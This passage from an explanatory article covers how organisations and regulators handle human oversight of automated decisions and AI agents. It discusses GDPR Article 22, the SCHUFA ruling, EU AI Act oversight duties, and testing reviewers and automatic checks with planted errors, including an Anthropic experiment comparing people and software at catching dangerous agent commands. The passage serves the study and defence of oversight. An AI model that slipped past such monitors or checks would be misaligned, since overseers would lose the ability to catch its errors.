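Amazon's alternative is "accountability end to end". Its logs record which agent acted and on whose behalf, and the person who deployed the agent remains responsible even if nobody approved a given step. IBM also wants people to be accountable at every stage of AI development, and has described reliance on a human in the loop as "liability laundering", according to The Next Web.

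This is an improvement, because the person who deploys an agent can usually limit what it does, whereas a reviewer at the end of the process often can't. But it could create another crumple zone if employees have little choice about using AI. Futurism reports that Amazon employees told the Financial Times the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. People should be held responsible for what they have the power to change. At the insurer, the manager who can lower the caseload, correct the threshold or switch off the system should answer for how it performs, and handlers should answer only for what they could reasonably have noticed.

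### Where the law still requires a person

An organisation must still meet its legal duties even if its checks catch more errors. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

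The article therefore doesn't always require approval in advance. If an exception covers the insurer's refusals, the insurer could let the system decide and have a person reconsider any refusal that a customer contests. This would help only customers who contest, so the insurer would still need to check random samples of uncontested refusals for errors.

A company can't avoid Article 22 just by adding a person who follows the machine. In the SCHUFA case, a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court of Justice rejected this argument for scores on which lenders drew strongly. Otherwise, the agency could have denied making a decision, the lender could have said its own staff made it, and the applicant would have lost the article's protection. The ruling matters to the insurer if its handlers nearly always follow a supplier's fraud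 score.

Regulators therefore look at what the reviewer can do. The EDPS calls oversight meaningful if the person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions. It says the organisation should presume the system is acting autonomously where operators rely heavily on its recommendations. The EDPS offers this as practical advice, not as a legal interpretation.

In the UK, which has its own version of the GDPR, the ICO expects reviewers to have the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge a decision, and to be able to influence senior managers. It wants their job descriptions and reporting lines to reflect this. Organisations should have a way to re-examine decisions if a reviewer proves unreliable, and should prevent reviewers' mistakes from corrupting the system's future decisions. The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers are given deliberately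 misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. The insurer's planted errors would serve much the same purpose.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Like the documentation duties, these requirements now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products.

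Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every output. It comes closest to doing so for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a watch list. There, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For most other high-risk systems, an organisation could combine automatic checks with people who monitor the results and can intervene, if this oversight works and no other law requires more.

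### Who has to prove that oversight works

Laws that require human oversight can give false reassurance if nobody tests whether the oversight works. Ben Green argued in 2022 that people mostly can't provide the oversight of government algorithms that policies require, so these policies make faulty systems look acceptable. He would shift the burden of proof to institutions, which would have to show that human oversight works before relying on it. He would also give the public a say in whether an institution adopts a system at all.

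The EDPS likewise recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment, and calls for standard measures of how well oversight performs. It also describes Johann Laux's proposal to build distrust into institutions, so that they plan for reviewers who make mistakes or have the wrong incentives. Under this proposal, organisations would publish test results for their human oversight.

Green's rule would require the insurer to report how many realistic errors its handlers catch, and how many correct decisions they overturn, at their normal workload. A sentence in its claims manual saying that a handler approves every decision wouldn't satisfy a regulator. Planting four errors a day for ten weeks would measure the catch rate to within about seven percentage points, at a modest cost for a company that already pays somebody to review 500 claims a day.

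Such a rule could block a useful AI system while leaving in place a worse human process that has never passed any test. Regulators can address this by asking for a comparison with the existing process, as the draft rules for medicines factories do. For the insurer, whose assessors also make mistakes, the test would be whether customers get fewer wrong decisions than before.

Whatever replaces approval should carry the same burden. Anthropic's experiment is a good model because it tested people and software on the same dangerous commands, but an independent organisation should repeat it and also report false alarms. The insurer could run a similar test, with an automatic check working in the background for ten weeks while handlers continue to approve every claim. If the check caught at least as many planted and real errors in windscreen claims as the handlers did, with no more false alarms,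 the insurer could stop approving those claims by hand where the law allows. Handlers could continue to approve the kinds of claim where they still do better than the check.
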